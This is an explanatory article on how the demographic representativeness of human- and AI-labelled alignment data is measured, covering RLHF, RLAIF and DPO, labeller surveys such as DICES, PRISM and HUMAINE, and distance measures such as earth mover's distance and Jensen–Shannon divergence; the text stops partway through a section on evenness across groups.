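# Demographic representativeness of AI-generated alignment data: how it is measured and when it differs from human-labelled data

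## What alignment data is and where a model can replace people

Alignment data consists of prompts, answers to those prompts, and labels recording which answer is better, which developers use to train a language model to behave as they want. In 2022, developers usually still collected tens of thousands of labels from paid workers. Language models now produce a growing share of the data, including the labels. Many of the questions people ask these models have no single right answer, so the data reflects somebody's norms whether or not anyone chose them. Demographic representativeness is how closely the judgments in the data agree with those of a specified population and of the groups within it, such as age groups or religious communities. Researchers can test for it in the same way whether the data comes from people or models, and neither source guarantees it.

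### How the data trains a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using trillions of words from the web, books and code. The model can then continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions.

Instruction data comes next, and it pairs each prompt with an answer worth copying. Supervised fine-tuning on this data makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with answers from a team of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A model can also write the answers. The developers of Stanford's Alpaca, for example, took their instruction data from GPT-3.5, a larger model that had itself gone through instruction training (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions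 for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

Preference data compares several answers to the same prompt, whereas a demonstration shows only one good answer. Each item consists of a prompt, two or more candidate answers (usually sampled from a model) and a label that picks the preferred one. The label is a human label if a person made the judgment and a model label if a language model did.

Comparisons of this kind usually train a reward model first, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard version. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons in which the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores *r*:

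$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training the reward model finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If 60 labellers in 100 prefer A, the fitted score for A exceeds that of the alternative by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. In reinforcement learning, the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This step needs no new human labels because the reward model supplies the scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

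*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO for short, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) begins from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

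where π_ref is the starting model, β the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for *r* expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models. When one substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z(x) cancels, because both candidates answer the same prompt. What remains is a quantity that developers can minimise directly, given a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*:

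$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

The exact solution also shows that training can nearly eliminate the answer a minority prefers. With the same 60–40 split and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the ideal trained model gives answer A 60% of the time when the penalty weight β is 1. When β is 0.1, the odds of A over B rise to about 58 to 1. Halpern and colleagues warn that a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability when the penalty is weak.

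### Feedback from people and feedback from models

This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. The other steps can stay the same. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of RLAIF, developed at the AI company Anthropic. This method, constitutional training, guides the process with a short list of written principles called the constitution.

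Constitutional AI has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, a model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, critiques its answer under a randomly drawn principle, and then revises it. The developers fine-tune a model on the revisions. In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt. A labelling model receives the conversation, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles, also drawn at random. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

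The researchers used the probability that the labelling model would continue with (A) or with (B) as the label for training the reward model. These probabilities measure the model's confidence, and nothing in the procedure ties them to the share of people who would choose (A). In a variant where the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the team clamped them to between 40 and 60 per cent because the trained model then behaved better. A label of 60 per cent in that variant may therefore reflect the team's limit rather than the model's confidence.

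A model can also replace people only in part. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 model labels about harmlessness. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts behind those model labels, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

AI feedback is now in wide use. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, a post announcing the constitution for its model Claude, stated that Claude uses the constitution to construct training data, including conversations, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) confirms the use of synthetic text from language models and lists preference data among the materials for reinforcement learning, but does not break these preference data down into human and model labels. Both documents cover only one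 developer. For the wider field, Ziems and colleagues describe synthetic data as an emerging trend in alignment and a growing one in instruction data.

The labelling prompt has changed along with the constitutions. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reproduces a version in which the model receives Claude's complete constitution, a prompt and any number of candidate answers. The model explains in two or three sentences which candidate is best under the principles, then gives that candidate's number, which doesn't show how close the runner-up came.

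### Four points of entry for a viewpoint

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model had absorbed the preferences of three groups: the labellers, the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions, and the OpenAI customers whose prompts set the subject matter. Most of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. A viewpoint can enter alignment data through the labels, the written principles or the prompts, and also through the candidate answers. Either a person or a model can produce each of these.

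Suppose a woman writes that her father died last month and asks how to get through the evenings. A religious answer might suggest prayer and the mourning customs of her faith, and offer the hope of seeing him again. A secular one might suggest a fixed routine, time with friends and perhaps a grief counsellor. This is a contested item, meaning one that people disagree about for reasons other than carelessness or misreading.

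The wording of a prompt influences what kind of answer it gets. A mourner who mentions that she has not been able to face Mass since the funeral invites an answer that draws on her faith, while one who asks for evidence-based ways to cope with bereavement does not. If the prompts come from the customers of one product, or from a model that writes variations on a few examples, they may leave out some kinds of mourner, in which case nobody collects judgments about how to answer them.

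The next step is to write the candidate answers. Suppose a model writes two secular ones, one recommending a counsellor and the other a support group. A devout labeller must pick one, and the dataset will record her choice as a preference for counsellors or for support groups, with no place for her actual view.

Human labelling also uses written principles, in the instructions that labellers receive. A principle that asks for the answer of a wise and friendly person leaves the grief question to whoever applies it, while one that asks for advice with scientific backing nearly settles it in advance. Rubrics, which list criteria for scoring an answer, are more specific. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check of an answer exists. A criterion that awards points for mentioning professional support would favour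 the secular answer.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not necessarily reply that nothing could have been done. It could point out that hindsight brings a clarity that was missing at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the owner cared. The passage is about honesty and does not rule out religious comfort, but the consolation it offers is secular, so a human or model labeller who reasons by analogy with it gets a secular pattern to follow. Askell and colleagues were aware of the general danger, since they also want Claude to avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views".

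The label is added last. A human labeller's upbringing influences the choice, and hired labellers are seldom a cross-section of any public. A default model label, meaning one from a model given no demographic profile, reflects tendencies the model acquired in training. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. A single label for the secular answer looks the same in the dataset whether nine in ten people would have agreed or barely half.

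Developers can repair errors at some of these points more easily than at others. If the labels are skewed, they can have different labellers redo them. But relabelling cannot add what the data lacks, such as a religious answer or a prompt involving a mourner.

### Three meanings of "representative"

A claim that data is representative needs a target population, the people whose views the data should represent. Suppose the target population is the adults of one country, and 60% of them prefer the secular answer for the grieving woman while 40% prefer the religious one. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Developers who call their data representative of these adults could mean that it matches the adults' average judgment, matches the whole distribution of their judgments, or contains every substantial viewpoint among them.

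Matching the average means reproducing the majority's choice or, for ratings, the mean. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF implicitly optimises for an "average" preference and treats the variation around it as noise. Halpern and colleagues state this more precisely. Given unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory that gives the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random rival. The top-ranked answer can be almost nobody's favourite. For example, suppose 45 people in 100 like the religious answer best, 45 the secular one, and 10 a bland remark that time heals, which everyone else ranks second. The bland remark beats each rival by 55 to 45 and gets the highest reward.

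Matching the distribution is a stricter requirement. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. For labels, this means that about 600 of 1,000 judgments on the original question should favour the secular answer and about 400 the religious one.

Coverage means that every substantial viewpoint is present, whatever its share. Sorensen and colleagues borrow the political term "Overton window" for the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and they call a set of responses Overton-pluralistic if it contains all of them. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and they suggest doing this by polling people and setting a minimum level of support, possibly with further top-down restrictions.

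A dataset can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose 1,000 prompts like the grieving woman's each have a secular and a religious candidate, and each is labelled by majority vote. The secular answer wins all 1,000. The labels match the majority's judgment every time, and both viewpoints are present, although the religious one appears only as the loser. But the labels no longer show the split of 600 to 400. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments reduce labels to a majority vote in this way. If a coin toss decides each label instead, coverage is still complete, but the average and the distribution are both wrong. A dataset with exactly 600 secular and 400 religious labels can still fail on coverage. If every religious candidate is Christian, Muslim labellers had to choose the closest available answer.

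Few people would want a chatbot that recommends prayer to a random 40 per cent of mourners. Sorensen and colleagues themselves note that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and that a model matching opinions proportionally would repeat harmful ones as often as people hold them. The case for keeping the full distribution in the data is that a split of 600 labels to 400 cannot be recovered from the majority view alone. A developer who has the split can still train the model towards the majority view, or towards asking the mourner about her beliefs first.

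Model labels can match the whole population's answers perfectly and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. A group here means the people who share a demographic attribute or a combination of attributes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures correctly predicts an even split overall, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 percentage points. Model labels could likewise attribute the secular answer to churchgoers and the religious one to unbelievers and still match the national figures. To detect such errors, a researcher needs the group distribution, which is the share of each group's members who give each label.

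## Who labels data by hand and how far groups disagree

Researchers need to know who gave each label to work out a group distribution. Early alignment datasets seldom included this information. Later datasets include more detail about a wider range of labellers. They show real differences between groups, but a person's demographic profile is a poor predictor of how that person will label.

### The first labellers

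*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides an early record of who labels data. To train a model to summarise Reddit posts, OpenAI hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and 21 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 62% were women, 43% were White, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. About 85% had a university degree, and nobody was 60 or older. The researchers noted that their labellers were more likely to be White and American, and argued that groups affected by a model should help label its data.

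The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment rather than seeking a cross-section of opinion, and hired labellers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. They trained the labellers to agree with them, tracked agreement throughout the project and fired the lowest performers. On one subset of the data, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

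That is a sensible way to get consistent summaries of a post about flea treatments. But if researchers used it for the grieving woman's question, they would train every labeller to pick the answer they favoured, and a more diverse workforce would change little.

### Datasets built to be broader

For one part of the *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the safety of a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. The conversations came from people who had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most labelling tasks. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made that rater's rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33%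 were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

The recruiters aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. Equal numbers make the groups easier to compare, but the pooled average then doesn't represent any country's population. In the final pool, about a quarter of the raters were White and nearly half belonged to Generation Z.

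In-house safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations, and their label differed from the diverse crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has a wider geographical reach, with 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Participants wrote their own prompts, but the instructions steered some conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. The dataset includes UK and US samples matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, although some skew remained. Participants as a whole are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them speak English and do paid online tasks.

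Kirk and colleagues used the two national samples to test how much the choice of labellers matters. They repeatedly drew a panel of people, found the model that the panel rated highest, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. In the US sample, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than representative panels of the same size did. Panels of 100 White people did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but left non-White people worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four or so on screen.

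Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) built the largest of these datasets, HUMAINE, from the judgments of 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). They recruited from 22 demographic groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns, and then chose the better one or declared a tie. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

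Petrova and colleagues found more disagreement by age than by ethnicity or politics, and they did not look at gender or education. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-placed models had scores too close to tell apart, so a slight change in preferences can move a model several places. The analysis controls for ethnicity and politics but not for the topic of conversation, which participants chose themselves, so some of the age gap may come from what older and younger people asked about. All three authors work at Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to such samples.

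HUMAINE also asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, and 65% of those comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when the question was which model was better overall. Most of the conversations were requests for information about subjects such as health, sport and cooking. In ordinary use, people often see no difference in values between two answers, so researchers who want to study contested items have to seek them out.

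### How far group averages differ

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between groups in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers on scales of toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings across 1,761 pairs of prompt and answer. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering so that some would be objectionable. The researchers later used the ratings to fine-tune models on the views of single groups.

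Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but this is less dramatic than it sounds because any difference on the five-point scale counted as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Each answer had about three raters. If 60% of people would choose "agree" and 40% "strongly agree", three randomly chosen raters would disagree 72% of the time.

Ali and colleagues estimated the differences between groups with an ordinal regression, which predicts ratings on an ordered scale from several traits at once, and allowed for some individuals being harsher than others. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated answers about 27 to 28% higher than liberals did on both sensitivity and emotional awareness. Black participants rated answers 58% higher than White participants did on sensitivity and 44% higher on emotional awareness.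 People in their fifties found the answers 40.6% less helpful than younger people did.

Percentages from a regression of this kind usually describe odds, not points on the scale. Read that way, the 18% means that if half of all women would rate an answer above a given level of toxicity, about 45% of men would. That gap could change the result of a close majority vote, but most men and women would still agree.

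Raters within the same group did not agree much. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 both among women and among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 among liberal, conservative, White and Black raters.

Which traits divide people depends on the question, so a developer can't assume that the groups that matter in one dataset will matter in another. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people whether a content moderator should treat two similar comments about different social groups alike. They chose 1,500 pairs of comments on which earlier labellers had disagreed most. Answers varied with age, politics and education. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose education ended with high school as for college graduates.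 Gender made no difference (an odds ratio of 1.01), although it had mattered for toxicity in the data of Ali and colleagues.

Some published group differences may also be weaker than they look, because a few people can produce thousands of labels. In POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness ratings, 262 people supplied 13,036 labels. If several unusually harsh raters are over 60, an analysis that treats every label as independent will make older people look harsher in general. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, gave each rater an individual baseline to avoid this. With these baselines, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself in POPQUORN or in a separate hate speech dataset, although an earlier analysis of POPQUORN had reported such effects.

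The remaining differences in POPQUORN concerned particular content. For example, hateful words influenced ratings more the older the raters were. The method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so the result is evidence against large general differences between groups but does not rule out small ones.

### Why demographics predict individuals poorly

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a model can learn to predict a person's labels from that person's demographics. They combined five datasets, including DICES, for a total of 147,648 labels from 2,614 people in the United States. They trained Llama 3, an open-weight language model, to predict the label a given person gave to a text. One version received only the text, another also received the labeller's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an identification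 number for the labeller.

When the model predicted how labellers from its training data would rate new texts, demographic information improved the predictions a little, and each labeller's identification number improved them far more. For labellers who were not in the training data, demographic information barely improved the predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the earlier improvement came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. The model had used the profile to identify the individual, so it had learned how one person labels rather than how a group labels.

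Other measurements support this. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that demographic and similar variables explained less than 10% of the variance in human labels for many language tasks. The figures are comparable in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that respondents' political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% in their confidence in banks.

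A low percentage of this kind is compatible with a wide gap between group averages. Take the grieving woman's question again, and suppose that the population consists of two equally large age groups. (These figures, too, are invented.) The secular answer appeals to 70% of the younger group and 50% of the older one, so to 60% overall. For a choice between two options, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share choosing the first option. Here that gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The part that lies between the groups is the average squared distance of the two group shares from the overall share:

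$$\frac{(0.7-0.6)^2+(0.5-0.6)^2}{2}=0.01$$

Age therefore accounts for 0.01 out of 0.24, or about 4% of the variance, and the remaining 96% lies within the age groups. Guessing "secular" for a stranger would be right 60% of the time. Knowing the stranger's age would not improve the guess, which would be right for 70% of younger people and 50% of older people, an average of 60%. With 1,000 randomly chosen people from each group, the 20-point gap would still be too large to be sampling noise, since its standard error would be only about 2 points.

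*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among labellers, warns against the ecological fallacy, which is the assumption that a group's average applies to each of its members. Weak prediction of individuals also does not show that the groups hold the same views. Orlikowski and colleagues leave open whether models might do better at predicting the distribution of a group's answers.

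A percentage for a whole dataset can also hide sharp divisions over particular items. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyses a dataset of tweets labelled for sexism, in which differences between tweets account for 92% of the variance in labels. Because almost everybody can tell a plainly sexist tweet from a harmless one, demographics can explain at most 8% of the variance, even if people disagree sharply about the doubtful cases.

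Averaging ratings across different kinds of text can also partly cancel out group differences that run in opposite directions. Maurer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more conservative labellers rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other people did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic.

### Two objections to human labels as a standard

All of this assumes that a label records what the labeller thinks. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues doubt that it always does. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that many make up a judgment on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in alignment data by finding cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice.

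In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs. One participant rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

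Roughly four pairs in five in PRISM, and nearly two in three in PluriHarms, stayed within 15 points. The PluriHarms pairs were similar, not identical, so some differences in score may have been justified. Ghafouri and colleagues do not want to abandon human feedback. They accept that many labels reflect stable preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better, and ask developers to check which ones do.

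The most useful result for comparing groups is that demographic traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. If people in every group are about equally inconsistent, and at random, labels vary more within each group, but no gap appears between group averages. Inconsistency may also be part of why individual scores were hard to predict, since no profile could predict a score that the same person would not repeat.

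Raters' inconsistency is not entirely random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Filtering out unreliable labellers may therefore also impose a stricter standard of harm, so developers have reason to publish results with and without the filter.

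Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that a model should not match people's aggregated preferences, even if developers could measure them perfectly. Raters reward answers that agree with them, and large populations hold views that few developers would want a model to repeat. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Kazeev and Phan would train models to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call these limits a floor, which majority opinion could not override.

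The argument is strong where a question has an answer that does not depend on opinion. If most labellers prefer a confident falsehood, that is no reason to teach it to a model. But Kazeev and Phan also describe many legitimate trade-offs that no outside benchmark settles, such as individualism against collectivism or direct against indirect speech. On these, they say, a model should present the range of reasonable views. Whether to offer a mourner prayer or a routine is one such question. They concede that people can dispute which questions belong in this group, and that any defence of their floor comes from within a particular tradition, so someone still has to judge which questions count as open.

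A developer who puts such a floor first can still use a record of people's views. In DICES, that developer may have good reason to side with the experts on the 30% of conversations that only they considered unsafe. The resulting data would follow a safety policy, so the developer could not also describe it as representing the crowd. Without the crowd's ratings, nobody would know how often the policy and the crowd's views differ.

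### Using human labels as the reference

When a study reports that model labels agree with human labels, it shows agreement with the people who supplied those labels. A model that matched the summarisation labellers of 2020 would mostly have matched a handful of OpenAI researchers. DICES can represent its American raters' views on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, but it provides little evidence of how those raters would want a grieving person comforted. Once researchers have named a target population, they still have to check whether any existing set of human labels comes close to representing it.

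Demographics predict an individual's labels only weakly, so a fair test would not require a model to guess one person's label from age and gender. Researchers can still ask the model for the distribution of labels within a group, but to check its prediction they need several members of that group to have judged the same item. Ali and colleagues collected about three ratings per answer, which is enough to estimate average differences over many answers but not the distribution of views on any one of them.

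Even DICES has few raters at this level, with 22 Latino raters in its final pool. If 60% of all Latino Americans would call a certain conversation safe, a random sample of that size would estimate the share with a standard error of about 10 points. If a model's estimate differed from the sample's by 10 points, either the model or the sample could be wrong about the group.

Human labels also need a reliability test. Researchers can measure how closely people match their own earlier answers if a dataset repeats a few items and records each label separately under an anonymous labeller number. Based on the PRISM figures, a model that came within 15 points of a participant's score four times in five would match that score about as well as the participant's own second attempt did.

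## How to compare labels with a population

When several members of a group and a model have labelled the same items, researchers can score the match in different ways, and two reasonable scores can lead to different conclusions about how well the model fits the group. Some measures compare single labels or averages, others compare whole distributions, and a few compare a model's accuracy across groups. All of them take the prompts and candidate answers as given, so they can't show whether the answer a group wanted was missing from the candidates.

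*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment attacking laws about what women may do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was on a five-point scale. The researchers also had Llama 70B, an open-weight model, rate it once as a man and once as a woman.

| | 1 (not offensive at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
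|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 70B as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 70B as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

### Agreement with individual labellers

The simplest method compares the model's label with each person's. A model that gives this comment a 3 agrees with two of the four men and one of the four women. To find out whether such a difference holds across a dataset, researchers score every pair of model label and human label as 1 (same) or 0 (different) and fit a logistic regression:

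$$\log\frac{P(\text{agree})}{1-P(\text{agree})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{gender}+\beta_2\,\text{race}+\beta_3\,\text{education}+\beta_4\,\text{entropy}+\beta_5\,\text{prompt}$$

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) used this design with three models and four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The entropy term measures how much people disagreed about an item. It is 0 when they all gave the same label and rises as their labels spread out. This term was by far the strongest predictor of agreement, partly because one model label can match at most half the people when they split evenly between two labels. Without it, a group that happened to rate the items people disagreed about more would look badly represented.

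The demographic terms had little effect, with probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. But this kind of regression only detects differences that run in the same direction across items. If a model's labels matched the men's on half the contested items and the women's on the other half, the gender coefficient would be zero. The method also treats a label one step away from a person's the same as one four steps away.

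### Distance from a group's mean

For ratings on an ordered scale, researchers often compare averages. With *K* points on the scale and a share *p_k* of the group at point *k*, the mean on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$\bar{v}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\frac{k-1}{K-1}$$

The men's mean is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375. The women's mean is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1, which is also 0.375. A model with the same mean would appear to represent both groups perfectly, although all the men gave moderate ratings and three of the four women chose an end of the scale.

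Means are still useful for showing whether a model is harsher or more lenient than a group, which a distance cannot show because it has no sign. Occhipinti and colleagues use means only for this purpose.

A correlation between means is an even weaker test, because a model that rated every item half a point too high could still have a correlation of 1. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a model's average predictions for 133 survey questions correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers. But in three of the study's four datasets, the predictions for a question varied less than the human answers, and they did not capture how individuals differed from the average.

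### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance (EMD) compares whole distributions on an ordered scale. It is the smallest total of probability mass multiplied by distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. Turning the women's ratings into the men's requires moving half of them from point 1 to point 2 (0.5 × 1) and a quarter from point 5 to point 3 (0.25 × 2), so the EMD is 1.0.

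The general formula uses cumulative shares. If *P_k* and *Q_k* are the shares of two distributions at or below point *k*, then

$$\text{EMD}(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|P_k-Q_k|$$

The men's cumulative shares at the first four points are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the women's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which again add up to 1.0. Many studies convert the distance into a similarity score:

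$$s(p,q)=1-\frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}$$

Here *s* = 1 − 1.0/4 = 0.75. *s* can be high even when two groups disagree, because it reaches 0 only if they sit entirely at opposite ends of the scale. If every man had chosen 2 and every woman 3, *s* would still be 0.75, even though no man would have given the same answer as any woman. Multiplying a difference in *s* by *K* − 1 turns it back into steps on the scale, which are easier to interpret.

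Occhipinti and colleagues measure what a demographic profile adds by subtracting the score a model gets without the profile from the score it gets with it. They call the difference Δ*s*. For this comment, Llama 70B scored 0.76 against the men without a profile and 0.91 with a male profile, so Δ*s* is 0.15. Its score against the women rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

### Distances for labels without an order

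Some labels have no natural order, such as a choice among three candidate answers. For these, researchers can use total variation distance, the share of labels that would have to change for the distributions to match:

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

A common alternative is Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD. It compares each distribution with *m*, the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

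Each of the two sums is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Computed directly between the men's and women's ratings, this divergence would be infinite, because half the men chose a rating that no woman chose. Averaging the two distributions first keeps JSD finite, and with base-2 logarithms it ranges from 0 to 1. For the men and women, total variation is 0.75 and JSD is 0.66.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the ratings. If all the men chose 1 and all the women chose 2, both measures would equal 1, the same as if all the women had chosen 5. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that a 2025 contest on learning from disagreement therefore used earth mover's distance (EMD), also called Wasserstein distance, for ordered scales. For the other datasets, it used Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation.

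With two candidate answers, as in most preference data, EMD and total variation both equal the gap between the actual and estimated shares of people who prefer a given answer. If 70% of a group prefer the secular answer to the grieving woman and a model estimates 60%, both distances are 0.10. JSD is only 0.008, because it grows roughly with the square of the gap. Studies that report accuracy as 1 − JSD would score this estimate 0.99.

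A low Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is easier to interpret when converted to percentage points. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports divergences of 0.011 to 0.023 for its best prompt format and describes the result as essentially the human distribution. On an evenly split two-option question, with base-2 logarithms, divergences of that size correspond to gaps of about 12 to 18 percentage points between the model's answers and people's. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) scored the same model answers with JSD and with a chi-square measure, and the models consistently looked closer to people under JSD.

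### Matching the most common label

A cruder measure is the share of items on which a model's most probable label is also the group's most frequent one. It is mainly useful for checking the distances, because how widely a model spreads its probability affects every distance but not which label it ranks first. Occhipinti and colleagues found that demographic profiles improved the *s* of base models, which have had no instruction training, by 0.014 on average. Base models spread their probability widely, so the gain could have come from reshaping a nearly flat prediction. But the share of items on which their top label matched the group's also rose, by 0.032.

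This measure's weakness is that a split of 51 to 49 counts the same as one of 99 to 1. Llama 70B, prompted to answer as a woman, gets a full score on the Reddit comment because 1 was the women's most common rating, even though the model gave almost no probability to the other two women's ratings.

### Evenness across groups

Once a model has an accuracy score *A_g* for each group, researchers can ask how evenly accuracy is distributed. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared nine models with survey answers from 59 countries and calculated four indices. Two of them use only the best and worst group: the largest gap, max *A_g* − min *A_g*, and the ratio min *A_g* / max *A_g*. The other two use all *N* groups:

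$$\text{CV}=\frac{\sigma_A}{\mu_A}\qquad\qquad \text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_g\sum_h|A_g-A_h|}{2N\sum_g A_g}$$

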